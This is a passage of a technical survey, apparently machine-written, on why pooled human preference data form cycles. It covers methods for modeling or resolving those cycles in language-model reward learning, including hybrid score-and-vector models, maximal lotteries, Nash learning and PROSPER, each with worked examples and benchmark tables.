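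Suppose the raters also make some errors, and each group has Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 0 and −2 for its first, second and third choices. In the pooled data, A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 59% of the time. A model with one score per response does best by predicting 50% for every pair, which gives a loss of 0.69 per comparison. A model that reproduced the pooled cycle perfectly would reach 0.68, and one that knew each rater's group would reach 0.27. The single-score model's extra loss therefore comes mostly from ignoring the disagreement between groups, and only slightly from failing to fit the cycle.

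### Checking that a split explains the cycle

Almost any split reduces the number of visible cycles. If a circular triad consists of three single judgments and each is assigned at random to one of three groups, all three land in the same group only one time in nine, so this meaningless split hides 89% of such triads. To test whether a real split is meaningful, one can shuffle the group labels many times and check whether the real labels remove more cycles than the shuffled ones. One can also check whether the split model predicts new judgments better than the pooled model does. Such tests are needed because treating every judgment as its own context would remove all cycles without explaining them.

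The win rates can also rule out a split in advance. In the four-response example, they add up to 2.49 around the cycle, but a mixture of transitive rankings can give at most 2. So if each pair went to a random sample of raters, no grouping of raters can explain the cycle, though a context that changes from pair to pair still could.

### Models for raters and groups

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each demographic group or each cluster of raters with similar choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) objects that this assumes each group's preferences are stable across contexts. Raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

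Other methods learn about the individual rater. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), an early example for language models, treats the user's context as an unobserved variable. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that each type of person has its own Bradley-Terry scores and trains one model to infer a new person's scores from a few of their comparisons.

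Mixture-of-experts models sit between these two approaches. They contain several scoring functions and a gate that weights them. In *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, the gate uses recorded facts about the context. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares a mixture with a single-encoder model. The two performed about equally well with 10 annotators, but with 100 the mixture did as well as before and the single-encoder model did much worse.

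Recording raters' traits does not help explain a preference cycle if the model uses them only to scale score differences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a model, with a larger factor for more reliable raters. If all the factors are positive, every rater has the same underlying ranking, so the model cannot produce a Condorcet cycle.

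### One score per criterion

If the hidden variable is the criterion, raters or judges can answer a separate question about each criterion. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues measured how this affects cycles, using 100 held-out prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset in which a language model has written a checklist for each prompt. The checklist for a request for a factually detailed and humorous sentence about vegan food, for example, could have separate items for detail and humor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote several responses to each prompt, and Qwen3-14B compared them in pairs. The judge saw the whole checklist and gave one overall preference in one condition, and judged each item separately in the other. Zhang and colleagues averaged repeated answers over both presentation orders.

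They counted how often the preferences contained a cycle of any length, and how often no response beat all the others. These rates can differ because a cycle among weak responses may still leave one response that beats all the others. Judging item by item lowered both rates but eliminated neither. With enough responses per prompt, both ways of judging often produced cycles. The paper shows the rates only in a chart.

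The comparison probably overstates how much splitting the data reduces cycles. The item-by-item rate is an average over items, so a prompt with one cyclic item out of six counts as one sixth. If each of six items had an independent 10% chance of a cycle, 47% of prompts would have at least one. Ties could also lower the rate, because two responses often satisfy a narrow item equally well.

### When nobody recorded the context

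Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the general problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity, the criterion and momentary errors. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, which is the Borda count.

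Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing it gives an average benefit of 1.2 but loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many there are.

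Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. In the simpler version, each response has a mean m and a spread s, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each step on a fixed ladder of scores. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's, with ties counting half.

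To detect hidden context, they compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. The rest comes from the spreads. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They also tested ordinary single-score models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers:

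| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², categorical | Single-score model prefers the jailbroken answer | Single-score model's accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the two criteria lowered r² in both versions. These data cannot contain a cycle because they have only one pair per prompt, so the method can find hidden context that a search for cycles would miss. But r² has no natural threshold. The categorical version gives 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same as the other version gives for the mixture. A low value can therefore be interpreted only by comparison with a similar dataset that has a single criterion.

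Predicting a distribution did not by itself reduce the preference for jailbroken answers. The rate was 30.5% for the model that predicts means and spreads and 32.1% for the categorical model. These rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4% when Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions, which penalizes answers that do badly on either criterion. With this ranking, accuracy on helpfulness was about 66%. They note that when the criterion is recorded, one could instead train two models and combine them explicitly.

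### Which cycles a spread of scores can represent

A mean and a spread for each response cannot represent a cycle of majorities, because the formula predicts that most raters prefer A to B exactly when A's mean is higher, and means cannot form a loop. On the three-group data, the best fit matches one of the three win rates and predicts about 50% for the other two. It gives two responses narrow spreads and the third a wide one, although raters disagree equally about all three. A response can therefore have a wider spread than the others without being more controversial.

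The categorical version can represent weak cycles like the one in a well-known set of three dice. Their faces are 1, 5, 9; 2, 6, 7; and 3, 4, 8. The second die beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each with probability 5/9. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives the exact limit on such cycles. Three independent distributions can each beat the next more than half the time, in a cycle, only if the smallest win rate plus the product of the other two is at most 1. Three equal win rates can therefore be at most 61.8%.

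The three-group cycle, at 67%, is too strong for the model because it draws the scores of A and B independently, as if different raters had scored them. In the real data, the same rater compares both, and if she ranks A first, we can infer a lot about where she puts B.

Halpern and colleagues keep that link by fitting a mix of whole reward functions. Each function ranks all the responses, and the share of functions that prefer A to B should match the share of raters who do. Three functions with equal weights reproduce the three-group cycle exactly. The approaches compare as follows:

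| Model | Three-group cycle | Cycle in the four-response example |
|---|---|---|
| One score | No | No |
| Mean and spread | No | No |
| Independent score distributions | No | No |
| Mix of whole reward functions | Yes | No, because the win rates sum to more than 2 |
| Scores that depend on a recorded context | Yes | Only if the context varies with the pair |

The mix does not need the raters' identities, but for the same reason it cannot be used to identify them. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair is tied, as it is if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The two populations have identical pairwise win rates, even though the first would accept B as a compromise and the second would accept A. The three-group cycle is an exception. Its win rates sum to exactly 2, and only three equal groups with those rankings can produce them.

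Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets. Mixes of two to four models matched the raters' vote shares better than any single model that predicts one winner per pair with certainty. Such a model is a weak baseline. In MultiPref, one of the datasets, 63% of raters agree with the majority on average. On a pair with that split, the model is off by at least 37 percentage points, whereas a constant prediction of 50% is off by 13. A Bradley-Terry model, which predicts probabilities, would have been a stronger baseline.

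Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) try to make the spreads more trustworthy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They point out that multiplying all means and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so this number can differ between prompts, which makes it hard to tell which prompt is more controversial. Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, only a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 fit both probabilities.

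However, their labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so they fix the scale without showing how much people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) checks its predicted distributions more directly, against repeated human annotations. The predictions were closer to the human distributions than simple baselines were, and they had several peaks more often where annotators were polarized.

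### The features decide which cycles a model can see

A reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a score from it. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses this fact to split the model's excess loss, which is how much its loss exceeds that of a model that knows the true win rates, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from differences between responses that the embedding doesn't capture. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding captures but no set of scores can match.

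Suppose response A cites a source, B gives an example and C does both. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the embedding records only whether a response cites a source, A and C have the same embedding. Together they win half of their comparisons with B, so the cycle doesn't show up in the embedded data. The excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. If the embedding records both features, the cycle does show up, but the model still cannot fit it. The excess loss is again 0.057, now all agreement cost.

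The experiments varied the number of embedding dimensions on synthetic data, Jester (people's ratings of jokes) and Sushi (their rankings of kinds of sushi). The synthetic data came from several types of annotator, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, which included a cyclic component that differed between types. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as dimensions were added, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Results on MT-Bench, a set of human judgments on chatbot dialogues, followed a similar pattern.

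The intermediate minimum does not justify giving a reward model fewer features. If each larger feature set contains the smaller one, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a model can leave unhelpful features unused. Any rise must come from how the experiment fits or restricts the scores. The paper's lower bound applies only to scores within a restricted range. Its warning that training does not automatically find a good balance is more useful. In the synthetic experiment, the total excess loss grew over ten rounds of alternating between fitting scores and shifting the responses towards high-scoring ones.

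Features that describe the rater have a different effect from features that describe the response. Each type of annotator in the synthetic data follows Bradley-Terry, so a model given the annotator's type could reduce the agreement cost to zero with any number of response features, provided they separate the responses. In Jester and Sushi, each person's ratings or ranking is transitive, so all the cycles come from pooling different people's preferences.

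### What to record

Most of these splits are impossible unless the people who collect the data plan for them:

| Split by | Record with each judgment | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | An anonymous rater ID | Some triads in which one rater judges all three pairs |
| Group | Traits that may affect the preference | Several raters from each group on the same pairs |
| Context | The user and purpose the rater should imagine | The same pairs under more than one context |
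| Criterion | The exact question and version of the instructions | A judgment of every pair on every criterion |
| Unknown variable | Every individual vote, not only the majority | Several raters per pair |

Existing datasets rarely have many raters per pair. Halpern and colleagues count an average of 3.5 raters per pair in HelpSteer2, 4 in MultiPref and about 7.6 in a set of Reddit summaries. They also point out that pairwise votes are not enough to determine what share of raters likes each response best. Measuring that share requires rankings of three or more responses, or asking raters which of several responses is best.

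### What splitting leaves unsolved

Small groups have little data. Confirming a 73% majority takes about 27 judgments on a pair. If a group makes up 5% of raters and raters are assigned at random, getting 27 judgments from that group takes about 540 judgments on the pair in total. With four raters per pair, the group would judge only about one pair in five. Sharing parameters between groups helps, but it also pulls a small group's scores towards everyone else's.

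Small subsets of the data are also more likely to contain no contradictions, in which case the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best fit. If one response wins 88% of the time, five judgments will all favor it 53% of the time, compared with 8% for twenty judgments.

Even with plenty of data, a system that gives one answer has to decide how to use the groups' different scores. If it knows the user's group or purpose, it can use the matching scores. Otherwise it must combine them, and a majority vote among the three groups reproduces the original cycle.

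Adding up the groups' scores always produces a ranking, but it gives more influence to groups that answer more consistently. Suppose the group that ranks the responses A, B, C makes fewer errors than the others, so its scores are 4, 0 and −4, while the other two groups have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for their own rankings. The totals are 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. The first group gets its ranking because its members make fewer errors, even though that doesn't mean they care more.

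Criteria raise the same problem. In the earlier example, A scored 3 for accuracy, 2 for clarity and 1 for tone, while B scored 1, 3 and 2, and C scored 2, 1 and 3. If accuracy has a weight of 40% and the other two criteria have 30% each, A wins. B wins if clarity has the 40% weight instead, and C wins if tone does. The comparisons do not determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

Finally, some cycles come from one rater applying one criterion in one context. The item-by-item judge in *Back to Blackwell* still produced cycles after the split. Some of these may be random errors, and others may come from a criterion that is still too broad. For example, a judge asked about clarity could weigh sentence length in one comparison and structure in the next. If a cycle persists after the comparisons are repeated and the data is split more finely, separate scores cannot represent it either.

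## Fitting a preference model that can represent cycles

A cycle that remains after both repetition and splitting calls for a model that predicts the result of each pair without first giving each response a single score. Several such models exist and can match a cycle's win rates, but they don't provide a score to maximize, so anyone using one to train a language model must also choose the training objective.

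### Reading both responses at once

The simplest design gives a network the prompt and both responses and trains it to predict the preferred response. A language-model judge works similarly. Such a network can represent any pattern of preferences, because it makes a separate prediction for every pair.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al.) describes two drawbacks of a model that reads two responses together. First, its prediction depends heavily on which response comes first, even when the order within each training pair is random. Averaging the predictions from both orders corrects this but doubles the number of model runs. Second, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of responses. Ten responses form 45 pairs, which take 90 runs in both orders, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only ten.

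### Giving each response a vector

The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues propose instead, also reads each response only once. It gives the response a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares the vectors by a fixed rule. With two numbers per response, x and y, the log-odds that response i beats response j are

s(i, j) = x(i) y(j) − y(i) x(j).

Swapping i and j reverses the formula's sign, so the two win probabilities always add up to 100%. If every response has y = 1, the formula becomes x(i) − x(j), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

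The log-odds that i is preferred to j also equal the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j, measured counterclockwise. So i beats j whenever j lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from i. Suppose A, B and C have vectors of length 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°. Each is a third of a turn from the next, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of sin 120° = 0.87, or a 70% win rate.

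Uneven cycles need different lengths or angles. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (−1, −1) for C reproduce the cycle in the four-response example exactly:

- A over B: 1 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 2
- B over C: 0 × (−1) − 2 × (−1) = 2
- C over A: (−1) × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1

The vectors of A, B and C point at 0°, 90° and 225°, which leaves no direction in this plane where D would lose to all three. For A and B to beat D, its vector must point between 90° and 180°, but C beats nothing in that range. The same problem arises with any cycle, because the vectors of all the responses that beat D must lie within the same half-turn, and those of three responses in a loop never do.

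The General Preference Model therefore allows longer vectors. It groups the numbers into pairs, applies the rule to each pair and adds up the results, using weights it computes from the prompt. Four numbers per response are enough for the whole example. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs may come to represent different aspects of quality, such as correctness or style.

Their version also fixes every vector's length at 1, which can distort the strength of ordinary rankings. If the vectors for A, B and C lie at 0°, 80° and 160° in a single plane, the model ranks them A, B, C. But the sine of the angle between vectors is 0.98 for each neighboring pair and 0.34 for A and C, so the model gives A a lead over C that is about a third of its lead over B.

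### Adding a score to the vectors

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each response both a score r and a vector, and sets

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + s(i, j).

One score and two vector coordinates reproduce all six comparisons in the four-response example. In fact they do so in more than one way:

| Response | Score, first fit | Vector, first fit | Score, second fit | Vector, second fit |
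|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| B | 0 | (0, 2) | 0.5 | (0, 1.5) |
| C | 0 | (−1, −1) | 0 | (−1, −2) |
| D | −2 | (0, 1) | −1.5 | (0, 0.5) |

For A over D, the first fit gives 0 − (−2) + 1 = 3 and the second gives 1 − (−1.5) + 0.5 = 3. The second fit has the scores from the Hodge decomposition, and its vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues prove that the split into scores and a cyclic part is unique if the cyclic part averages to zero for every response, which holds when the vectors average to zero. Training doesn't force the vectors to do so. In their model based on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, the vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the cyclic term may therefore contain part of the ranking, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

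They justify the extra score with a two-part theorem about a response that beats every member of a cycle. First, the vector model needs at least four coordinates to represent such a response, for the same reason that D did not fit in the plane. Second, for any fixed number of coordinates, there is a cycle for which the model cannot represent such a response.

The proof of the second part covers less than this suggests. It gives the members of the cycle the same evenly spaced positions in every plane and shows that no further vector can beat them all. But those win rates need only one plane, and if the model places the cycle there, a second plane is free for the dominant response. If a cycle needs every plane, the model may be unable to represent a dominant response as well, but Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with twice as many coordinates as there are responses can reproduce any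 win rates strictly between 0 and 100%. The score therefore reduces the number of coordinates needed and probably makes training easier, but longer vectors could represent the same win rates without it.

In the hybrid model, the fixed vector length limits the cyclic term, so a large enough lead in score always outweighs it. But Huang and colleagues clip the scores to a fixed range, so such a lead is possible only if the range is wide enough.

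### Tests on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested the vector model on their four cyclic datasets, which they built from UltraFeedback so that each response beats the next on a different criterion. Each dataset had 216 to 363 examples. The vector model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry.

This confirms that a language model with a vector output can learn cycles in practice. It is weaker evidence that the model would recognize new ones, because training made 50 passes over each small dataset and the test pairs, though different, came from the same dataset as the training pairs. The cycles also came from switching criteria without recording the switch, so a model that received the criterion as an input could have matched every label with ordinary scores.

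Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beat the other three on all the chosen criteria. Three of the six pairs then include the dominant response, and the other three form the cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to pick out the dominant response, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. A model that gives each response a single score could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

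The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner than a four-coordinate vector model and ended with higher accuracy. A two-coordinate vector model never learned the cycle, as expected from the theorem. Four coordinates are enough to represent these preferences, so the four-coordinate model's lower accuracy must come from training.

### Gains on ordinary benchmarks

The more widely quoted results come from standard tests of reward models. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same collection of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses:

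| Model | Based on Gemma-2B-it | Based on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| Vector, 2 coordinates | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| Vector, 4 coordinates | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Score plus 2 coordinates | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Score plus 4 coordinates | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The best Gemma-based hybrid beat the best vector model by 1.23 points and Bradley-Terry by 1.70. The gain with Llama was 0.85. Small design changes had effects of a similar size. Removing the prompt-dependent weights lowered the smaller Gemma hybrid's score by 1.14 points, while removing the fixed vector length raised the larger Llama hybrid's score by 0.58. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell how much of the 1.23-point gain is chance variation between runs.

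None of this gain can come from predicting cycles correctly, because the labels in RewardBench 2 cannot form any. Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties part of the test, in which several answers are equally valid. The hybrid improved there from 37.25% to 39.22% with Gemma and from 73.53% to 74.51% with Llama. These percentages fit a set of 102 questions, which makes the improvement two questions with Gemma and one with Llama.

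On the original RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues reported that the vector model beat Bradley-Terry by 7.44 points with Gemma. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the lead was 1.23 points. The vector models with two and four coordinates scored 80% to 81% in both papers, but Bradley-Terry rose from 74.85% to 79.76%. Most of the original gain therefore seems to reflect a weak baseline.

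The next question is whether these models produce better language models. Huang and colleagues used each one to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. With the preference models based on Gemma, the results were:

| Preference model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.13 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08 | 40.9 | 8.08 |
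| Vector | 40.25 | 42.1 | 7.70 |
| Hybrid | 43.00 | 43.6 | 8.11 |
| Hybrid, cyclic term phased in | 44.75 | 46.8 | 8.24 |

The advantage was smaller with preference models based on Llama. The plain hybrid scored 40.62 on AlpacaEval, against 40.56 for Bradley-Terry, and the phased-in version scored 41.90. On MT-Bench the phased-in version ended at 7.86, below the starting model.

The phased-in version, which had the best results, is also weak evidence for the value of modeling cycles because it never used the cyclic term at full weight. In round t, its schedule multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic term has no weight in the first round, 29% in the second and 42% in the third. After the first round, without the cyclic term, it scored slightly higher than the plain hybrid on AlpacaEval (40.33 against 39.72) but lower on Arena-Hard (36.7 against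 39.3).

Another side effect of the vector model is longer answers. In the main AlpacaEval comparison by Zhang and colleagues, language models trained with it had a higher raw win rate than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 pairings, but in only two after adjustment for length. In the most extreme case, the average answer was 3,249 tokens long, compared with 1,969 under Bradley-Terry.

A better test, which none of the experiments above ran, would start from loops that recurred when raters repeated the comparisons. It would hold out some judgments on those pairs and measure how well each model predicts the held-out win rates. The baseline should be a Bradley-Terry model with as many extra parameters as the cyclic one, so that a gain could not come from size alone.

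### The maximal lottery

Every response in a cycle loses to another, so a common approach is to choose among the responses at random. A maximal lottery, or von Neumann winner, is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time. The idea goes back to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984), and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution always exists.

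In the four-response example, D gets no probability because A does at least as well as D against every opponent. Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C, and measure each result by its margin, the win rate minus the loss rate. A beats B by 0.76, B beats C by 0.76 and C beats A by 0.46. In a maximal lottery, an opponent that always gives one of these three answers must break even:

- against A: 0.76b = 0.46c
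- against B: 0.76a = 0.76c
- against C: 0.46a = 0.76b

The second equation makes a and c equal, and the others make each 1.65 times b. The shares must add up to 1, so the lottery is about 38% A, 23% B and 38% C. An opponent that always answered D would win only 15% of the time.

B gets the smallest share even though Bradley-Terry ranks it above C. B offsets C's advantage over A in the mix, and because that advantage is small, a small share is enough. In any cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two.

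| Policy | Worst opponent | Win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 27% |
| Always B | A | 12% |
| Always C | B | 12% |
| A, B and C equally often | A | 45% |
| Maximal lottery | A, B or C | 50% |

The lottery depends only on the win rates, while Bradley-Terry scores also depend on how often raters compared each pair. In the earlier balanced cycle, collecting ten times as many judgments on A against B gave A the highest Bradley-Terry score, but the lottery still gives each response a probability of one third. Adding an exact copy of B doesn't change the probabilities of A and C, because the two copies split B's share.

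Modeling the cycle changes little when the cycle is balanced and has equal numbers of judgments. Training on Bradley-Terry scores leaves the responses in the same proportions as in the reference model. If those proportions were equal, they are already the maximal lottery.

The solution also depends on what training maximizes. General Preference Optimization, the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose alongside the vector model, maximizes average log-odds instead of the win rate. With log-odds of 2, 2 and 1 as the margins, the solution to the example is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C.

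### Nash learning and self-play

Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt and solve the equations, so training has to approach the lottery by sampling. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two language models. As Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, one model tries to maximize and the other to minimize

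P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, reference) + τ KL(π′, reference),

where π and π′ are the two models, P is the win rate that a pairwise preference model predicts, and each KL term measures how far a model has moved from the reference model. With τ = 0, the solution is a maximal lottery. A larger τ keeps both players closer to the reference.

The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides. In each round of self-play, it writes several answers to a prompt, and the preference model compares them. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(ηw) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here w is the answer's average win rate against the model's own answers, and η sets the step size.

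In the four-response example, suppose each response starts with a probability of 25%. A's average win rate is then 65%, B's is 60%, C's is 52% and D's is 23%, so A gains most at first. As A becomes more common, C does better, because C beats A. The increase in C then helps B, and the increase in B helps A again. The probabilities can keep cycling without settling.

The usual guarantee covers the average of the models from all rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that an average over T rounds comes within a distance proportional to 1/√T of the solution. Their experiments run for three rounds and evaluate the model from a single round, which the theorem does not cover. Some newer algorithms have guarantees for the final model.

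A few rounds may still be enough when the cyclic part is small. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a similar iteration that starts from the reference model. They prove that its first step approximately reproduces ordinary reward-based training, where each answer's reward is its average advantage over the reference model's answers. The second step adds the main correction for the cyclic part, and later steps add only smaller ones.

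Nash learning produces a model whose answers are random by design. Running the model at temperature zero removes this randomness, because it then always gives its most likely answer. The next section discusses whether random answers are acceptable.

### Several criteria at once

A maximal lottery needs one win rate per pair, so someone must first combine accuracy, clarity and every other criterion into a single judgment. A Blackwell winner avoids this. It is the mix whose lowest win rate across all opponents and criteria is as high as possible.

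With several criteria, a mix of responses can no longer always guarantee a 50% win rate. Suppose A always beats B on accuracy and B always beats A on clarity. Against an opponent that always gives A, a mix that gives A half the time wins only 25% on accuracy, because it ties when it gives A and loses when it gives B, and a tie counts as half a win. It also wins only 25% on clarity against an opponent that always gives B. Any other mix does worse on one of the two. If the opponent and the criterion were known in advance, copying the opponent would guarantee 50%. The order of play therefore matters, so self-play no longer works, because it relies on the order not mattering.

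In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues train for this goal without a second model by adding a penalty that keeps the opponent close to the reference model. The best opponent then has an exact formula, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(−w/β), where w is the trained model's win rate against that answer and β is the strength of the penalty. This puts extra weight on the answers that beat the trained model. They call the solution the maximum entropy Blackwell winner and their algorithm PROSPER.

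For each prompt, the algorithm samples answers from the current model and from the reference model, and a judge compares them on every item of a checklist. The algorithm finds the item on which the current model does worst and shifts probability towards the answers that do well on that item, giving the most weight to the hardest opposing answers.

In the PROSPER experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on prompts from WildChecklists, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. The main baseline, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), scores each answer separately on each checklist item and combines the scores using weights set by another language model. Two simplified versions of PROSPER show which parts matter. In one, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole checklist, and in the other, the opponent is always the plain reference model.

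| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER's large lead over RLCF is weak evidence about the effect of handling cycles, because the two methods also use different kinds of judge. RLCF's judge evaluates one answer at a time, while PROSPER's compares pairs. The version of PROSPER with a fixed opponent is a more useful comparison. In that version, each answer has one win rate per criterion, which acts as an ordinary score, so cycles have no effect. The full method beat it by 0.6 to 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and by about 4 points on AlpacaEval. That gap is the best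 available estimate of what an adapting opponent adds, but Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error, and a stronger opponent could help even without cycles.

On 500 held-out prompts, the judge preferred PROSPER's answers to the starting model's about three quarters of the time and to RLCF's about two thirds. The same judge guided the training, so this comparison favors methods trained on its pairwise verdicts. The average over five tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

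Zhang and colleagues also limited the influence of noise in their experiment by training only on the pairs of answers with the largest differences, which the theory does not require. This leaves out many pairs on which the judge was unsure. Near-ties produce most random cycles, so the filter probably removes many of those cycles before training.

### Leaders, followers and Markov chains

Pásztor and colleagues avoid random answers by letting the players move in turn. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Without penalties, neither gains anything from randomizing. In the four-response example, the Leader would answer A because its worst defeat is the mildest, and the Follower would reply with C. The Follower would reply to B with A, and to C with B.

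The method suits users who can ask for another try. Suppose three equal groups of users form a Condorcet cycle over three answers, and one user keeps asking until she gets her favorite. Independent draws from the maximal lottery produce it within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. With a Follower that moves around the cycle, the figures are 67% and 100%. A system that only avoided repeating answers would do equally well here, so the example supports varied retries in general as much as it supports this game.

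In their first experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to play both Leader and Follower, and scored the results with the same preference model that guided training. The Leader tied with a model trained by Nash learning. The Follower beat that model 59% of the time and its own Leader 61% of the time, but using it requires generating a second answer. When they asked the Nash-trained model to improve its own answers, the new versions won only 49% of the time, so training for the Follower's role seems to matter.

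In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Follower scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval after adjustment for length and the Leader scored 35.0, compared with 8.8 for the starting model. But on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, the Follower scored 61.9, below both the Leader at 71.7 and the starting model at 67.5. The starting model's own score dropped to 59.9 when it had to revise an earlier answer, and Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the longer input caused the drop.

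Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. They propose using a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. From the current answer x, the process moves to answer y with probability proportional to the reference model's probability for y times e^(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) increases with people's preference for y over x. The new policy gives each answer a probability equal to the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

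If all four answers in the example are equally likely under the reference model and U is the log-odds, the chain spends about 38% of its time on A, 30% on B, 30% on C and 2% on D. It always gives weak answers some weight, and it gives B more weight than the maximal lottery does. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part is small, the chain and Nash learning give nearly the same result, which is close to that of reward-based training. Their results are theoretical and don't establish whether the chain or Nash learning produces better answers when the cyclic part is large.

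### Noise and the number of comparisons

A model that can represent cycles can also learn false ones from noisy votes, because it is flexible enough to fit each one exactly. Bradley-Terry averages over these cycles because it cannot represent them.

The maximal lottery can magnify such errors. Suppose C's win rate over A in the four-response example were 51% instead of 73%. The lottery would then choose A 49% of the time, B 1% and C 49%. If C's win rate over A were two percentage points lower, at 49%, A would beat every other response and the lottery would always choose it. Few datasets could establish which side of 50% a close pair is on, since even a 55% majority takes about 620 judgments to confirm. A penalty for diverging from the reference model makes this change less abrupt, and a preference model that shares parameters across prompts averages out some of the noise.

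A model that can represent cycles also has more to estimate. For four responses, Bradley-Terry needs three score differences, but there are six separate win rates. For ten responses, the numbers are 9 and 45. Vectors with few coordinates reduce the number of estimates by assuming that cycles follow a simple pattern, and a network that reads text can apply what it learns from one prompt to another. But if the training data have only one pair per prompt, they contain no complete cycle for any prompt. Any cycle the model predicts among three responses to a new prompt is then extrapolated from pairs on other prompts, and checking it requires new comparisons of all three pairs.

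## Should the system inherit, smooth or flag a cycle?

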